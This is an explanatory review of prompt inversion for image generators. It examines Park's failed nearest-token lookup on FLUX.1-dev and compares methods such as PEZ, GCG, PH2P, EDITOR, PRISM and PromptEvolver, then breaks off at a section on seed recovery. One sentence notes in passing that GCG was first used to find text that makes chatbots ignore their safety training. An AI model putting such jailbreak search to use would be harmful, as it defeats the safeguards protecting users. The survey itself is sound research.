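To invert FLUX.1-dev, Park searched for a soft prompt that would reproduce a target picture, then looked up the vocabulary token closest to each embedding in that prompt. The tokens made no sense, but random numbers would have produced the same kind of tokens with about the same scores. The lookup therefore reveals little about the model, although Park took the result as a sign that the embeddings do not map back to recognisable words.

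### Park's search

Park used FLUX.1-dev with its weights rounded to 4 bits each to save computing resources, and pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Park started with Gaussian noise for ten token embeddings of 4,096 numbers each and a pooled embedding of 768 numbers for the whole prompt. Park then used AdamW to adjust these embeddings to reduce the mean squared error between the target and the picture that the model made in a single denoising step.

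At several points in the search, Park fed the embeddings back into the model and generated pictures with 50 denoising steps. The preprint includes these pictures but no score for how closely they match the target, so it is unclear whether the search found a working soft prompt.

To get from embeddings to words, Park computed the cosine between each embedding and every token in a vocabulary. Park used T5's vocabulary for the ten token embeddings and CLIP's for the pooled one. These were the best matches before the search and after 200 steps:

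| Embedding | Step 0 | Cosine | Step 200 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | processus | 0.0656 | lessness | 0.0589 |
| 2 | purposes | 0.0684 | purposes | 0.0672 |
| 3 | Protocol | 0.0673 | Protocol | 0.0682 |
| 4 | integrate | 0.0672 | combinaison | 0.0730 |
| 5 | bun | 0.0674 | pamant | 0.0585 |
| 6 | Kampf | 0.0641 | titude | 0.0609 |
| 7 | father | 0.0781 | father | 0.0777 |
| 8 | alter | 0.0603 | alter | 0.0661 |
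| 9 | ratio | 0.0792 | ratio | 0.0797 |
| 10 | media | 0.0588 | dangerous | 0.0597 |
| pooled | lina | 0.1469 | lina | 0.1415 |

Park also computed the CLIPScore between the recovered text and the target for three kinds of picture. Over 100 steps, the score fell from 0.1901 to 0.0992 for a clear object, barely changed for a detailed landscape (0.1817 to 0.1813) and rose from 0.1843 to 0.2097 for an artistic image. The recovered text changes only when one of the nearest tokens changes, which probably explains why the clear object had the same score, 0.1252, at steps 25 and 50. Replacing one unrelated word with another can raise or lower the score, so the fall for the clear object is not evidence that the search was losing information about the picture.

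Park suggests that the low cosines could come from a highly compressed or abstract latent space, or from a mismatch between the flexible forward mapping and the more constrained inverse problem. Neither explanation is needed if the cosines are no lower than expected by chance.

### The chance level

At step 0 the embeddings are pure noise, so they contain no information about the image. Their ten highest cosine similarities average 0.0676, and after 200 steps the average is 0.0670. Park did not calculate the average expected by chance. The calculation below is new and uses a standard approximation for the largest of many random numbers.

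If an embedding points in a random direction in d dimensions, its cosine with any given token is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√d. This is because the cosine is the coordinate of a unit vector along the token's direction, and the squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. For T5, where d is 4,096, the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

The best of N tokens does much better than a typical one. Let t be the best cosine measured in units of 1/√d. It lies near the value that only one token in N would be expected to exceed. For a bell curve, this gives

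N × e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)) ≈ 1

Taking logarithms and solving approximately for t gives

t ≈ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N))

and the best cosine is t/√d. The two vocabularies give:

- T5 (N = 32,128, d = 4,096): 4.02 / 64.0 ≈ 0.063
- CLIP (N = 49,408, d = 768): 4.12 / 27.7 ≈ 0.149

Park's cosines are close to both figures. The pooled embedding's cosine is 0.1469 before the search and 0.1415 after it, slightly below the chance level. It is higher than the token embeddings' cosines only because the pooled embedding has fewer dimensions. The formula gives the most likely value of the best cosine, and the average is a little higher, about 0.065 for T5. The cosines for "father" and "ratio" are unusually high, with a probability of roughly 1% each, but they were just as high before the search.

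The calculation assumes that the tokens' directions are evenly spread. Real token embeddings tend to cluster, which lowers the chance level as a smaller vocabulary would. The effect is modest, since even 10,000 evenly spread tokens would give a chance level of 0.058.

The table also suggests that the search barely turned some of the embeddings. The seventh embedding's cosine with "father" started at 0.078 and was still 0.0777 after 200 steps. If the embedding had turned by 45 degrees in a direction unrelated to "father", the cosine would have dropped to about 0.055. Half of the ten nearest tokens never changed, and neither did "lina", so the lookup largely reflected the noise that the search started from.

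### Which embeddings FLUX.1 receives

This lookup might have failed even with a perfect soft prompt. A language model such as T5 first replaces each token with a fixed embedding from a table. Its encoder, a stack of network layers, then adjusts each embedding according to the words around it. The table has only one entry for "bank", but the encoder's output for the word depends on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

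FLUX.1 receives the output embeddings of two text encoders, T5 and CLIP. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, has published no official technical description, so *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the source code. T5 supplies one contextual embedding per token, and CLIP supplies one pooled embedding for the whole prompt. The model computes both before denoising begins and uses them unchanged at every step. AMD's *Flux architecture deep dive* lists encoder outputs of the same sizes as Park's embeddings. A widely used program for running the model lets users supply these embeddings instead of a prompt, according to its manual, Hugging Face's *Flux*.

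Park does not specify which embeddings represented the vocabulary tokens. If they came from the input tables, the lookup compared embeddings from before the encoder with embeddings from after it. These have the same number of dimensions, so their cosine can be computed, but there is no reason to expect an encoder output to lie near the table entry for its own word. If Park instead ran each token through the encoder alone, the comparison would be fairer, though the token embeddings would still lack the context of a sentence.

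The mismatch is worse for the pooled embedding, because no single token can represent a whole prompt. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), FLUX.1 uses the pooled embedding only to scale and shift values inside the network, and its embeddings of individual words come only from T5.

A simple control would be to encode a known prompt, such as "a red apple on a wooden table", and run the same lookup on the result. If "apple" did not rank near the top, the lookup could not recognise a correct answer, and its failure on Park's embeddings would be uninformative.

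### What one denoising step leaves out

Park fitted the embeddings to a single denoising step because running the whole process for every update takes a lot of computation. FLUX.1-dev normally needs about 50 steps to make good pictures, according to Hugging Face. FLUX.1-schnell is built to work with far fewer and would have suited a short search better.

Greenberg describes the type of training that FLUX.1 uses, called rectified flow. It mixes a training picture with noise in varying proportions:

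mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture). The model works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The network takes the mixture, t and the prompt, and learns to predict picture − noise, the direction from the noise to the picture. Training minimises the squared error.

At t = 0 the mixture contains no trace of the picture, so the prediction with the lowest expected error points towards the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. If a prompt fits a black cat (0) and a white cat (1) equally well, guessing black gives an average squared error of ½, while guessing grey (0.5) gives ¼. A single step from pure noise therefore tends to produce a blurry average. With 50 steps, the first few produce only a hint of a cat, and each later step starts from a mixture in which the cat is already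 a little closer to black or to white.

Park's loss compared the target with the image produced by the single step. Embeddings could score well by matching the target's broad colours and layout, but the loss did not measure their effect at the other 49 steps. Embeddings fitted this way may produce a different image when all 50 steps are run, and a good prompt may score badly because its one-step image is blurred.

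### Working prompts with the wrong words

A better search might still find embeddings that reproduce the picture and lie near irrelevant words. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, demonstrated this with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million weights. They kept the model fixed and placed a soft prompt in front of each text that it had to classify. They then adjusted the soft prompt so that the model gave the right labels, while a penalty kept it close to the embeddings of an unrelated text:

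loss = classification error + γ × (squared distance from the unrelated text) / (number of tokens)

They set γ to 0.01 and repeated the search for 62 unrelated texts on each of five tasks, three times each. Thirty-two of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. They then replaced each embedding with its nearest token and measured how much of the unrelated text this recovered. For comparison, they fitted soft prompts of the same length without the penalty.

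| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 ratings (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 ratings (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews as well as an unconstrained prompt did, although its nearest tokens formed a short computer program that keeps a number within limits. Accuracy dropped by about 1.5% on average whether the soft prompt was forced to resemble a correct description of the task or irrelevant text.

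Khashabi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the embedding space. Every token is the nearest one for a region around it, so infinitely many embeddings translate into the same word. A deep network can respond very differently to two points in the same region because every layer can enlarge the difference between them. In line with this, the accuracy lost on SST-2 shrank from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest. Very short prompts gave the search less freedom, and prompts of only four tokens translated into less than 60% of the unrelated text.

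Their searches started at the unrelated text and were penalised for moving away from it, so they show that such prompts exist, not that an ordinary search would find one. They also worked with the input embeddings of a language model, whereas Park adjusted encoder outputs. Still, nearest tokens are clearly a poor guide to what a soft prompt does, since they can read as fluent English and be wrong. Park's nonsense words therefore could not have shown that the embeddings were meaningless, even if the cosines had been well above chance.

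### Keeping the embedding and giving up the words

For some purposes nobody needs to read the prompt. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which teaches a text-to-image model a new word for an object or a style. The user supplies three to five pictures, for example of a particular teapot. The program adds a placeholder word, S*, to the vocabulary and searches for its embedding, v*, while all the model's weights stay fixed:

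v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − predicted noise‖²

Here ε is the noise the program adds to one of the pictures. The average is over the pictures, random noise, random amounts of noise, and neutral sentences such as "A photo of S*". An embedding can score well only if it helps at every stage of denoising, whereas Park's had to work at only one. The new embedding also goes through the text encoder like any other word, so the model receives only embeddings that its encoder can produce.

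Gal and colleagues used a model with 1.4 billion weights and started from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat". The search took 5,000 steps and about two hours on two graphics processors. Users could then use the new word, S*, in other sentences, such as "A photo of S* on the moon". Measured by CLIP similarity, the generated pictures were about as similar to the user's pictures as those pictures were to one another. But CLIP similarity is not very sensitive to exact shape, and the researchers acknowledge that the method often captures an object's general character but not its precise shape. Many of their published examples are the best of 16 attempts.

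Embeddings that moved far from those of real words reproduced the object in more detail than embeddings that stayed close, but other text in the prompt then had less effect on the picture. Rankings from a survey with 600 responses to each of two questions showed the same trade-off. An embedding may therefore have to lie far from those of real words to describe something that has no name. Descriptions written by people, some up to 30 words long, captured the objects less well than the single embedding.

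In textual inversion, S* is useful because of the pictures it produces. The method succeeds without recovering an original prompt, since an input such as a photograph of a teapot was never generated from one.

### Turning an embedding back into a sentence

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, combined a search over encoder outputs with a trained network that turns the result into readable text. For most of their tests, they used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an earlier text-to-image model. The method has three steps:

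1. BLIP writes a caption for the target, and the model's text encoder turns it into embeddings.
2. Gradient descent adjusts those embeddings for 1,000 steps to reduce the mean squared error between the target and the generated picture. Each picture takes five denoising steps from the same starting noise.
3. A decoder turns the adjusted embeddings into a sentence. A second network encodes that sentence, compares the result with the adjusted embeddings and revises the wording to bring the two closer.

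The decoder was trained on 8.84 million texts paired with their embeddings. When Li and colleagues replaced the adjusted embeddings with the nearest vocabulary tokens, the cosine similarity between the adjusted embeddings and their replacements was 0.167, compared with 0.737 when they used the decoder. In a separate test on embeddings of 2,500 real captions, the decoder's sentences matched the originals with a BERTScore of 0.969. BERTScore compares two texts by the embeddings of their words, and identical texts score 1.

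Li and colleagues tested the full method on 100 images from each of four datasets. In the table below, CLIP similarity compares the target image with one generated from the recovered prompt. Perplexity measures fluency and is low when a language model assigns each successive word a high probability.

| Dataset | CLIP similarity | BERTScore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.796 | 0.908 | 81 |
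| LAION | 0.826 | 0.832 | 187 |
| Flickr30k | 0.776 | 0.900 | 90 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.807 | 0.823 | 105 |

EDITOR's prompts are far more readable than those from PEZ and PH2P, which search over real tokens and produce prompts with perplexities from about 7,300 to 11,800. Its BERTScores are less impressive because PEZ's barely readable prompts also score about 0.8. MS COCO, LAION and Flickr30k pair existing pictures with captions, which favours a method that starts from a caption. On DiffusionDB, which contains prompts that people typed into an image generator, EDITOR scores only 0.823, against 0.803 for PEZ.

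Recovered prompts are perceptually coherent but only partly match the originals, usually keeping the subject and changing the details. "A slice of pie on top of a white plate near a fork" became "there's a piece of cake on a plate with a fork", and two cows sitting on dirt and grass became two cows standing in the grass.

The starting caption matters a great deal. On a set of Flickr images, starting from random embeddings instead of a caption lowered the CLIP similarity from 0.784 to 0.658. BLIP's unimproved captions reached 0.720 in a similar test, so searching from a random start did worse than not searching. The prompts from the random start were still fairly fluent, with a perplexity of 159, because the decoder is trained to produce English and does so even when the embeddings describe the picture badly.

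EDITOR also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses T5 and CLIP encoders, as FLUX.1 does. Its CLIP similarity there was 0.785, compared with 0.829 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in the same test. Li and colleagues did not try FLUX.1-dev, but their results make it unlikely that embeddings of this kind are inherently unreadable. Unlike theirs, Park's search started at random, used a single denoising step and looked up the nearest tokens. Any of these differences could have prevented it from finding a sentence.

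## Searching for the prompt behind a Stable Diffusion image

Prompt inversion is the search for a text prompt that reproduces a given generated image. Li and colleagues searched over embeddings and used a trained decoder to produce the wording. Other methods search over the wording directly, so they always return a hard prompt, meaning one made of real tokens. Researchers have tested most of these other methods on versions of Stable Diffusion.

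These searches find prompts that match an image better, by CLIP score, than the prompt that produced it, but a captioning model that does no searching gets closer to the original wording.

### Why CLIP stands in for the generator

Testing each candidate prompt by generating a picture from it and comparing it with the target is impractical for a token-by-token search, as Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. One method they tested tries 512 candidates at every step and would need at least one picture for each. Over 3,000 steps, that is about 1.5 million pictures for one target, which would take nearly 18 days at one picture per second.

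Using the generator's gradient also takes a lot of memory. Generating a picture takes about 50 denoising steps, and carrying the error back from the finished picture to the prompt requires the intermediate results of every step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, put the memory needed at about 750 gigabytes for the first version of Stable Diffusion, when a high-end graphics processor had about 80.

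With CLIP, the program computes the target's image embedding once, and each candidate then costs a single pass through CLIP's text network. The loss can be written as

L(p) = 1 − cos(T(p), V(y))

where p is the prompt, y is the target picture, and T and V compute the embeddings of text and image. Williams and colleagues add that CLIP gives the same score every time, whereas a generator makes a different picture from each starting noise. CLIP is also a natural choice because Stable Diffusion itself processes prompts with a CLIP text network.

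However, CLIP similarity measures whether a text describes a picture, not whether a generator would produce that picture from it. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) point out that CLIP handles spatial relations badly. A prompt that puts a dog on the wrong side of a cat may score about as well as the correct one, even though a generator could draw a different scene from it.

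### Moving between real tokens

An ordinary gradient step almost never lands exactly on a token. Rounding to the nearest token after every step can stop the search altogether, because a small step rounds straight back to where it started. PEZ, a method from 2023, avoids this by keeping a soft prompt ξ alongside the hard prompt. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the program repeats these steps:

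1. Replace each embedding in the soft prompt with that of its nearest token. This gives the hard prompt, Proj(ξ).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the hard prompt.
3. Apply the step to the soft prompt: new ξ = ξ − η ∇L(Proj(ξ)).

At the end, it returns the hard prompt with the highest CLIP similarity.

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 2 and 5, with a loss of (e − 4.5)². The best token is 5. With a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at 0 and rounds to the nearest token after every step will move to 0.9, round back to 0 and never get further. PEZ also moves to 0.9 but keeps that value as its soft prompt. The nearest token is still 0, where the gradient is −9, so the next step takes the soft prompt to 1.8. The nearest token is now 2, where the gradient is −5, so four more steps take the soft prompt to 3.8, where the nearest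 token is 5.

The search doesn't settle at token 5, because the gradient there is +1 and slowly pulls the soft prompt back below 3.5, the midpoint between tokens 2 and 5. The search then returns to token 2 for one step. Williams and colleagues saw something similar with real prompts. Prompts along PEZ's path had a much lower CLIP similarity on average than those from the other searches, but PEZ's occasional peaks were about as high.

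Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, works only with hard prompts. Researchers first used it to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. With 20 tokens and CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408, there are nearly a million ways to replace one token. GCG estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient:

estimated change in loss = gᵢ · (e_new − e_old)

Here gᵢ is the gradient at position i, and the other two terms are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. The program draws 512 at random from the replacements with the best estimates, computes the actual loss for each and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

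Random search also tries 512 replacements at each step but picks them without a gradient. It performed so much like GCG that Williams and colleagues ask why the gradient makes so little difference. One possible reason is that the gradient's estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Another is that 512 random replacements already cover the possibilities fairly well. The chance that at least one of them is among the best 1% of all replacements is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4%. Both methods found prompts close to their best within 25 steps and then barely improved.

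Williams and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which builds a prompt from left to right, one token at a time. It can combine CLIP similarity with a language model's estimate of how likely each token is to follow the previous ones. They ran it with and without the language model, which directly tests what such a prior contributes.

### Using the diffusion model's own gradient

*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) introduced PH2P, a computationally practical way to search with the generator instead of CLIP. Like textual inversion, PH2P adds noise to the target image and uses the error in the model's prediction of that noise as its loss, but it looks for existing tokens instead of an embedding for a new word. Each update uses one randomly chosen noise level instead of generating a whole picture, so the memory needed does not grow with the number of denoising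 steps.

PH2P uses only the noisier half of Stable Diffusion's 1,000 noise levels, from 500 upwards, because the prompt has little effect on the loss at lower noise levels. Mahajan and colleagues took a picture generated from a prompt about a cabin on a snowy mountain and compared the losses for different prompts. Up to about level 400, the loss for "Two dogs playing" was very close to the loss for the true prompt, and the losses moved apart only at higher levels. At low levels the picture is still visible through the noise, so the model can predict the noise with little help from the text.

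Like PEZ, PH2P computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens and uses it to update a soft prompt. Mahajan and colleagues call this delayed projection, because the search projects the soft prompt itself onto real tokens only at the end. PH2P chooses its steps with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses earlier gradients to estimate how the slope is changing.

The tests of PH2P used 500 images and Stable Diffusion v1.5. On photographs from the COCO dataset, the CLIP similarity between the target and the newly generated pictures was 0.77 for PH2P and 0.72 for PEZ. PH2P's score fell to 0.72 when it used all noise levels and to 0.65 when Adam replaced L-BFGS.

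PH2P's prompts contain many relevant words but are not sentences. One includes "pavilion", "pagoda", "japanese" and "hilltop", but also "resources" and "mainland". PH2P's BERTScore was 0.820, against 0.802 for PEZ. This score measures how similar the prompts are to captions that people wrote for the photographs. Because the photographs were not generated from prompts, the test measures how well PH2P describes and reproduces an image, not whether it can recover a prompt.

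Williams and colleagues doubt that noise predictions can guide a search reliably, because the prompt has a strong influence only within a narrow range of noise levels. They did not include PH2P in their comparison.

### Comparing the searches with the true prompts

Williams and colleagues took 100 user prompts from DiffusionDB, generated ten pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and ran every method on every picture. PEZ, GCG and random search each ran for 3,000 steps. The researchers then generated two new pictures from each recovered prompt. Because they knew the original prompts, they could compare the recovered prompts with the originals as well as the new pictures with the old ones.

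They compared the token searches with two methods that write ordinary English. BLIP-2, a successor to the captioner BLIP, simply writes a caption.

*Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which needs only black-box access to the generator. A vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, writes a prompt for the target. An image generator makes a picture from the prompt, and a vision-language model rates the result. The next request includes the earlier prompts, pictures and ratings so that the model can revise its wording. Williams and colleagues ran six of these searches in parallel for five rounds, using GPT-4o-mini and SDXL-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. PRISM tried about 30 prompts per target, compared with about 1.5 million for GCG.

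On CLIP similarity to the target, every token search beat PRISM, BLIP-2 and the true prompts. GCG and AutoDAN with its language model scored highest, closely followed by PEZ. The other measurements gave a different order:

| Prompt | Text similarity to the original | KID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 1 by definition | −0.001 | 209.8 |
| PRISM | 0.440 | 0.0385 | 262.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.397 | 0.0489 | 270.1 |
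| PEZ | 0.346 | 0.0482 | 280.4 |

Text similarity is the cosine between a separate language model's embeddings of the two prompts. Unrelated texts usually score near 0. AutoDAN with its language model reached 0.355, while GCG, random search and AutoDAN without the language model scored lower than PEZ.

KID, the kernel inception distance, measures how far the pictures from a recovered prompt differ as a group from those of the original prompt. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and a function k scores how similar two lists are. The distance is then

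KID = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between groups)

Suppose k averages 0.50 among the original pictures, 0.54 among the new ones and 0.50 between the two groups. The KID is then 0.50 + 0.54 − 1.00 = 0.04. If both groups come from the same prompt, the three averages are equal except for chance, so the KID is close to 0. Chance can also make it slightly negative, which is why the true prompts have a KID of −0.001.

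Small sets of pictures inflate the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Williams and colleagues compared 10 original pictures with 20 new ones, so even pictures generated from the true prompts had an FID of about 210. KID is more informative here because its value for a perfect recovery is known.

PEZ and BLIP-2 had nearly the same KID, and PRISM's was somewhat better. With so few pictures per prompt, the difference of 0.01 is less certain than the finding that all three scores were well above zero. PEZ's higher CLIP similarity therefore gave it no clear advantage over a simple caption in reproducing the pictures, and its wording was further from the original.

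### What the methods made of a goblin

One of the original prompts asked for a friendly goblin with a big human nose, wide eyes, dark hair and big ears, covered in branches and moss. It also asked for a portrait in the style of three named fantasy artists. Williams and colleagues list the 20-token prompts that the methods recovered from one of its pictures. These are the most relevant parts:

| Method | Creature | Other relevant words |
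|---|---|---|
| PRISM | "Friendly green goblin face" | "smiling", "tangled branches" |
| BLIP-2 | "green troll" | "leaves and branches", "smiley face" |
| AutoDAN with language model | "Green Elf head" | "smile", "Magic Treefolk" |
| PEZ | "orc" | "goofy", "smiling", "scary", "creepy" |
| GCG | none | "greener", "ears", "trees", "criticalrole" |
| Random search | "goblin" | "grin", "grassy", "oaks" |

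PRISM recovered the creature, its mood and the branches. Only GCG recovered the ears, and no method recovered the nose, the eyes, the dark hair or any of the artists' names. These names may well have affected the picture's style, but other names or a description of the style could have had much the same effect.

Several of the recovered prompts mention the colour green, which the original did not. The generator presumably associates goblins and moss with green. An inversion method has only the finished picture, so it cannot distinguish what the writer requested from what the generator added.

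The token "criticalrole" refers to a web series based on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Williams and colleagues suggest that this single token carries many associations with fantasy creatures. One of the three artists, Jeff Easley, is known for his Dungeons & Dragons illustrations, so the token might also capture some of the style his name contributed. A search over tokens can find such shortcuts because its result does not have to be a sentence. The shortcuts are useful for studying what a model associates with a word, but they differ from the words the writer typed.

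### Why a better search can move away from the original

Once a search has passed the original prompt's CLIP similarity, any higher-scoring prompt it finds must be a different one. Stopping earlier would not help, because the searcher doesn't know the original's score and many other prompts may share it.

A search can easily find a prompt with higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the true prompt, because people do not write prompts to maximise that similarity. The goblin prompt uses tokens for grammar, artists' names and double brackets around "human", which some programs treat as emphasis. It also includes details that the picture may not show clearly. A search can replace all of these with words that CLIP associates strongly with the picture.

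Bayes' rule shows what is missing from the CLIP score. The probability that prompt p produced picture y is

P(p | y) ∝ P(y | p) × P(p)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the generator makes this picture from p, averaged over the unknown starting noise. The second is the probability that somebody would type p. CLIP similarity is a rough substitute for the first factor. PEZ, GCG and random search leave out the second, which is equivalent to assuming that every sequence of tokens is equally likely.

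Suppose a meaningless string of tokens is ten times as likely as the true prompt to produce the picture, but people are a million times less likely to type it. The true prompt is then 100,000 times more probable as the source. A search that scores prompts only by how likely they are to produce the picture would still return the meaningless string.

The results fit this explanation. The two methods that write natural English recovered more of the original meaning than the others, and AutoDAN did better with its language model than without it. Part of the difference could come from the text-similarity measure, since a model trained on ordinary sentences may give too little weight to relevant words in a jumbled prompt. But AutoDAN's pictures were also closer to the originals when it used its language model, and comparing pictures does not depend on how natural the prompt sounds.

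Ordinary English is only an approximate prior for prompts, because people who use image generators often write lists of keywords, styles and artists. A captioner is unlikely to write this way. Prompt-stealing models learn the style from pairs of prompts and images.

### Fluent prompts since 2025

Newer methods produce much more readable prompts by using language models to write them. Tests of these methods mostly measure how well the prompts reproduce pictures.

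Visually guided decoding (VGD), which appeared in 2025, searches for a prompt without using gradients. A language model writes the prompt one token at a time, and CLIP similarity to the target image helps choose between the likely continuations. Buchnick and colleagues compared VGD with PEZ on five sets of images by generating new pictures and measuring their CLIP similarity to the targets. VGD's scores ranged from 0.02 below PEZ's to 0.02 above. VGD's main advantage is that people can read and edit its prompts. The comparison tested only how well the prompts reproduced the images, so it gives no evidence that VGD recovers original prompts better than PEZ.

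PromptEvolver, which Buchnick and colleagues published in April 2026, applies a genetic algorithm to whole prompts:

1. A vision-language model looks at the target and writes ten different prompts of about 50 words.
2. The program picks pairs of prompts, favouring those with better scores. The vision-language model compares each pair with the target and combines their accurate parts into a new prompt.
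3. In one case out of ten, the model also corrects or adds a few details.
4. An image generator makes three pictures from each new prompt, and an image-similarity measure scores them against the target.
5. The program keeps the ten best prompts, old or new, and repeats the process for five generations.

The search tries about 60 prompts and generates about 180 pictures per target, whereas GCG would need 1.5 million pictures. A modern vision-language model makes good suggestions from the start, so it is practical to test every one with the generator. The search also works with any generator that returns pictures, including closed ones.

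The fairest comparison in the study is with the same vision-language model writing 60 prompts at once, after which the program simply picks the best. Both methods used the generator FLUX.2-klein-4B. The table shows the results for 100 COCO photographs when CLIP similarity guided PromptEvolver. All four columns compare the new pictures with the targets:

| Method | CLIP | BLIP | DreamSim | SigLIP |
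|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| VGD | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 60 prompts at once | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| PromptEvolver | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Buchnick and colleagues note that the earlier methods were developed for other generators, so part of the large gap between the first two rows and the last two may come from the generator. They attribute the 60-prompt baseline's strong results mainly to its vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which is more capable than the models used in the earlier methods.

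Evolution raised CLIP similarity by 0.04, but it raised SigLIP similarity by only half as much and slightly lowered DreamSim, a measure designed to agree with human judgements. On the other four image sets, CLIP similarity rose by 0.05 and DreamSim fell by 0.01. When the search optimised DreamSim instead, DreamSim rose by 0.01 or 0.02. The optimised score therefore still overstates the improvement, although far less than in a search over unrestricted tokens.

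Ninety-four volunteers compared the two methods' pictures with the targets, and the evolutionary search made a real but modest difference to their judgements. They preferred PromptEvolver's pictures in 521 of 956 comparisons (54.5%). Their preference for it was strongest on Lexica, a set of AI-generated images (62.9%), but for portraits of celebrities they preferred the simpler method 56.2% of the time.

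All these results measure how well images were reproduced. Four of the five sets are not collections of AI-generated images, so most of the targets have no original prompt. Lexica's images do have original prompts, but comparing images cannot show whether PromptEvolver found them.

In one failed example, the target showed a man in a tuxedo with an undone bow tie. The recovered prompt included the tuxedo but not the tie, and the generator added a neatly tied one. A generator fills in what usually goes with a tuxedo, so a thorough description of an image may list things that were never in its original prompt.

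### Prompts for editing and advertising

Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues (*Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly*, CVPR 2026) looked for prompts that people can edit afterwards. For example, replacing "skier" with "snowboarder" should change the person in the picture without changing the trees.

Devulapally and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. At every step, CLIP similarity to the target influences which tokens the model chooses. A penalty discourages tokens whose roles overlap, so that each idea has its own place in the prompt. They report that the search takes about a tenth as long as earlier methods.

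The supplement to *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly* reports the CLIP similarity between the targets and new pictures. The researchers gave the same recovered prompts to three generators:

| Generator | Devulapally and colleagues | VGD | PEZ | CLIP Interrogator | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SDXL | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
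| FLUX | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

CLIP Interrogator is an older tool that combines a caption with phrases that CLIP places near the image. The new method scored highest with every generator, but its lead over VGD was 0.04 with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and only 0.01 with FLUX. The choice of generator mattered at least as much as the method, since PEZ's prompts scored higher with FLUX than the new method's did with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

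The two comparisons from 2026 also rank the older methods differently. Buchnick and colleagues found that CLIP Interrogator achieved higher CLIP similarity than PEZ on all five of their image sets. In the table above, it scores 0.06 to 0.09 lower than PEZ. The two groups used different images and generators, and possibly different versions of CLIP, so small differences in image similarity are weak evidence that one method is better in general.

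The improvement was larger for editing. The researchers replaced one concept in each recovered prompt, generated a picture and checked its content with automatic questions. With FLUX, the new method scored 0.90 and VGD 0.71.

They also repeated the cycle of recovering a prompt from a picture and generating a new picture from that prompt, starting each round with the latest picture. The CLIP similarity to the first picture fell from 0.71 after one round to 0.57 after four with the new method, and from 0.67 to 0.52 with VGD. Each recovered prompt leaves out part of the picture, which the generator replaces with something else.

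These tests measure reproduction, readability and editing, but not whether the search recovers the original prompt. Many of the example targets come with a human caption that the search did not use, but these captions were written for finished pictures and are not the prompts that produced them.

*Automatic Prompt Engineering for Scalable Prompt Inversion in Text-to-Image Ad Generation* (Ding, Zeng and colleagues, ACL 2026) adapts PRISM for advertising. The intended users start with an ad designed by a person and want many variations that keep its visual content.

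Language models rate single pictures unreliably, so this version, PRISM-DUEL, asks the model to compare two and explain which is better. A duelling bandit, an algorithm that learns from pairwise preferences, uses the answers to improve the prompt. It has to divide its comparisons between options that already look good and options it has little data on.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. They report that, compared with strong baselines, it consistently produced pictures that matched the reference more faithfully and prompts that were easier for people to interpret. Neither result measures whether the method recovers the original prompt, and in the intended use no original prompt exists, because a human designer made the advertisement.

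## Recovering the random seed and the starting noise

A diffusion model's picture depends on its starting noise as well as its prompt. An attacker who knows the model can find the exact seed for many pictures from widely used tools by trying every possible seed. Knowing the seed makes a search for the prompt somewhat more accurate. Another method runs the denoising backwards to approximate the starting noise. This approximate noise can reproduce a picture closely, but it reveals little about the prompt.

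### Why the noise matters to a prompt search

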